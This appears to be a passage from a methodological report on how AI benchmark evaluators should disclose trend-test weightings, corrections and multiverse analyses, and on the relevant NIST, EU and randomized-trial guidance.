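- **Counts for each group.** With the number of tasks and successes in every group, a reader can apply any weights. Percentages are not enough. Rates of 33%, 50% and 60% give p = 0.022 with 30, 40 and 50 tasks, but p = 0.11 with half as many.
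- **The result for each task.** Readers can use these to move slice boundaries, compare scoring rules and check whether related tasks succeed or fail together. The file should give each task's group, its length or difficulty rating, its family of related tasks, and the outcome of every attempt.
- **Every weighting, slicing and scoring rule the evaluator tried, with its result.** Without this list, nobody can calculate an adjusted p-value for the search.
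- **When the evaluator made each choice.** The dates show whether a nominal p-value can be taken at face value.
- **The correction.** "Adjusted p = 0.046" could come from several procedures. The report should name the procedure and the tests that it covers.
- **The smallest and largest z over all monotone weights.** These show how much the conclusion depends on the weights, even if the evaluator tried only one set.
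- **An "exploratory" label for any analysis the evaluator chose after seeing the results.** Readers can then treat it as a suggestion to test on new data.

These items let readers rerun a test with other weights. Readers can do this for the published tests on GPT-4o's Markdown failures and on false alarms in Anthropic's models only because Lee and Kang and Fukui reported enough to recover the counts.

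### Two versions of one paragraph

Suppose the evaluator in the running example planned to use all three weightings and to adjust for the choice among them. An inadequate report might read:

> The model's success rate increased significantly with reasoning effort, from 33% at low effort to 60% at high effort (Cochran–Armitage trend test, p = 0.022).

Every number in this sentence is correct, but the p-value should be the adjusted one, 0.046. A reader cannot tell whether the evaluator committed to (0, 1, 2) in advance. The sentence also leaves out the number of tasks, the weights and whether the test was two-sided.

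A sufficient version might read:

> The model attempted 120 tasks once each and solved 10 of 30 at low effort, 20 of 40 at medium effort and 30 of 50 at high effort. Before we had access to the model, we registered a two-sided test at the 5% level based on the largest z from three weightings. The nominal p-values were 0.022 for (0, 1, 2), 0.035 for (0, 1, 1) and 0.064 for (0, 0, 1). The p-value adjusted for choosing among the three is 0.046 (maximum test). Over all monotone weights, z ranges from 1.85 to 2.31, so the trend is significant under some weightings but not others. We used one scoring rule, excluded no tasks and tried no other groupings. After seeing the results, we made the exploratory observation that the gain was larger from low to medium effort than from medium to high. The accompanying file lists the result for each task.

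This paragraph is several times longer, but most of the additions are single numbers. It also makes the evidence look weaker, as it should, because an adjusted p-value of 0.046 is close to the significance threshold and some reasonable weights give no significant trend.

An evaluator who chose the weights from a plot could still write an honest report: "We chose the weights (0, 1, 2) after plotting the success rates. A test that allows for any choice of weights gives p = 0.069, so we treat the trend as exploratory."

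### Reports that show every defensible analysis

Some researchers avoid choosing one analysis by reporting many. In a multiverse analysis, they list the defensible options for each decision, then run every combination. The benchmark described earlier, with 3 ways to form tiers, 3 thresholds and 4 scoring rules, would produce 36 results. A specification curve displays such results in order of size, with marks underneath to show which options produced each one. Readers can see whether most analyses agree and which decision affects the results most.

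A multiverse report is good protection against an evaluator who would otherwise show only the most favourable result, but someone still has to decide which weightings are defensible. Suppose the evaluator in the running example reports the share of weightings that give a significant trend. With the two jumps, (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), the share is one in two. Adding (0, 1, 2) makes it two in three. Using (0, s, 1) instead, with s from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, makes it nine in eleven. The share rises from 50% to 82% even though the data are the same each time.

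Thomas and colleagues similarly argue that nothing constrains which robustness checks researchers run and report, and that agreement among hand-picked analyses puts no limit on the error rate across all the analyses they could have run. Balaji and colleagues describe a related argument by Del Giudice and Gangestad that most multiverse reports never justify their list of alternatives. Poor analyses can make a solid finding look fragile by disagreeing with the good ones. One response is to ask independent raters which options are equivalent, as Heyman and colleagues proposed in 2025.

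A list drawn up in advance can also miss decisions that matter. When Bertran, Fogliato and Wu sorted their AI analysts' choices using a fixed list of categories, about a third of the 1,120 items did not fit, as Balaji and colleagues point out. In a 2022 study with human teams, the choices researchers had identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in results.

A multiverse report also needs a joint test, because a count of significant results has no p-value of its own. The shuffling procedure described earlier can provide this test, using a summary such as the smallest p-value or the median z. The plan has to specify both the summary and the list of analyses.

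### The costs of disclosure

If an evaluator publishes the tasks, developers may train on them, by accident or on purpose, and later results will overstate what models can do. The Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. Evaluators can still publish results for each task under an anonymous identifier, but a developer that has kept its model's answers may be able to match them with the published results and work out which ones the grader accepted. This risk is greatest for multiple-choice questions. The evaluator could instead give the task-level results to an independent auditor, or publish them when the benchmark is retired. Counts for each group reveal almost nothing about the items, so there is rarely a good reason to withhold them.

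Readers may not study all 36 results in a long report, and they may not need to. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, asked 48 people about their beliefs on a data question before and after showing them analyses by an AI agent. When people saw a single analysis with an extreme result, their beliefs tended to move too far towards it. When they saw several analyses, they relied less on the extreme one and ended up closer to the median of all the possible results. Nine analyses helped little more than three. Participants also rarely suggested specific alternatives, so an evaluator can't expect readers to ask about weights the report leaves out. A sensible compromise would be to show about three contrasting weightings in the text and put the rest in a file.

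Nobody can verify an evaluator's claim to have tried no other weights. Thomas and colleagues note that checklists have limited effect because they rely on what researchers report about themselves. Disclosure can put honest evaluators at a disadvantage, because a report that lists 36 analyses looks less convincing than one that mentions only the best.

Complete logs help, and the Network advises evaluators to keep the full record of every run, label each one as debugging, development or final test, and note which settings they tried and discarded. But evaluators can delete logs, and AI agents can run a large search cheaply on a separate computer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also mention the concern that AI-generated multiverses could make selective reporting easier by supplying many results to choose from.

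Outside checks are stronger than the researchers' own account. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out four levels of transparency. At the first, researchers state what they did, and at the second, they share the plan, data and code. At the third, an independent party confirms that the plan is complete and predates the data, and that the code produces the reported results. At the fourth, other researchers repeat the analysis, try reasonable alternatives or collect new data. The guidelines advise caution about studies that stop at the first level, because it offers only the researchers' statement.

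Readers who have the counts can also run Pearson's test, which covers every possible weighting, so they don't have to trust the evaluator. With the results for each task, they can make a similar check on slices and thresholds, but not on scoring rules that the evaluator left out of the file.

### What current guidance covers

The most relevant US guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations released in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary and aimed mainly at the technical staff who run evaluations. One of the draft's three parts is about analysing and reporting results. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a second draft to public comment until 22 February, this one on evaluating uplift, or how much AI improves people's performance.

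The Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2. Of the practices in this section, it includes preregistration, separate items for the final evaluation, a record of discarded settings, and a clear statement of how the evaluator combined several attempts at one task. It also calls for standard errors or confidence intervals. It does not cover the interpretation of results, where a rule about trend weights would belong. An evaluator could therefore follow all these practices and still choose the weights after seeing the results, unless the preregistered plan named them.

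The guidelines for randomized trials come closer to the problem. They apply to experiments in which people work with or without AI, and explicitly leave out pure benchmark evaluations, but several of the 33 guidelines would carry over well:

- Researchers should name a single primary outcome before the experiment. If they change it after seeing the data, they should report both versions.
- They should not switch to new metrics because the original ones showed no effect.
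- They should report all sensitivity analyses and separate the planned ones from the rest.
- They should choose subgroups in advance and test directly whether the effect differs between them.

The last of these matters when a report compares trends. If a trend is significant for one model and not for another, the two trends may still be about the same. The evaluator has to test the difference, and according to the guidelines, such a test needs roughly four times the sample of a test for a main effect.

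The guidelines also recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, but a stricter threshold does not replace correcting for having tried several weightings. They are untested, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that following them improves research.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter. According to the Network's guidance, an appendix to that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The reproducibility requirement alone would not reveal a search for the best weights, because rerunning the reported test on the same data would give the same nominal p-value. Whether a nominal p-value chosen from several would fail the internal validity requirement depends on how regulators interpret that requirement.

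The quality of benchmark results has legal importance in the EU because the AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). The paper reviewed about 100 studies and found recurring problems, including inadequate documentation and failures to distinguish signal from noise.

Developers' own reports often omit information more basic than trend weights. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a short standard summary of how a model was evaluated and tries it on three popular models. The summaries are meant to be easy to write, but consistent details about the three models were difficult to gather. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, Canada's innovation department, observes that disclosure norms vary and argues that evaluators need to share enough about their methods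 for others to interpret the results accurately. For a trend test, the minimum would be a table of counts, the weights and the date the evaluator chose them.
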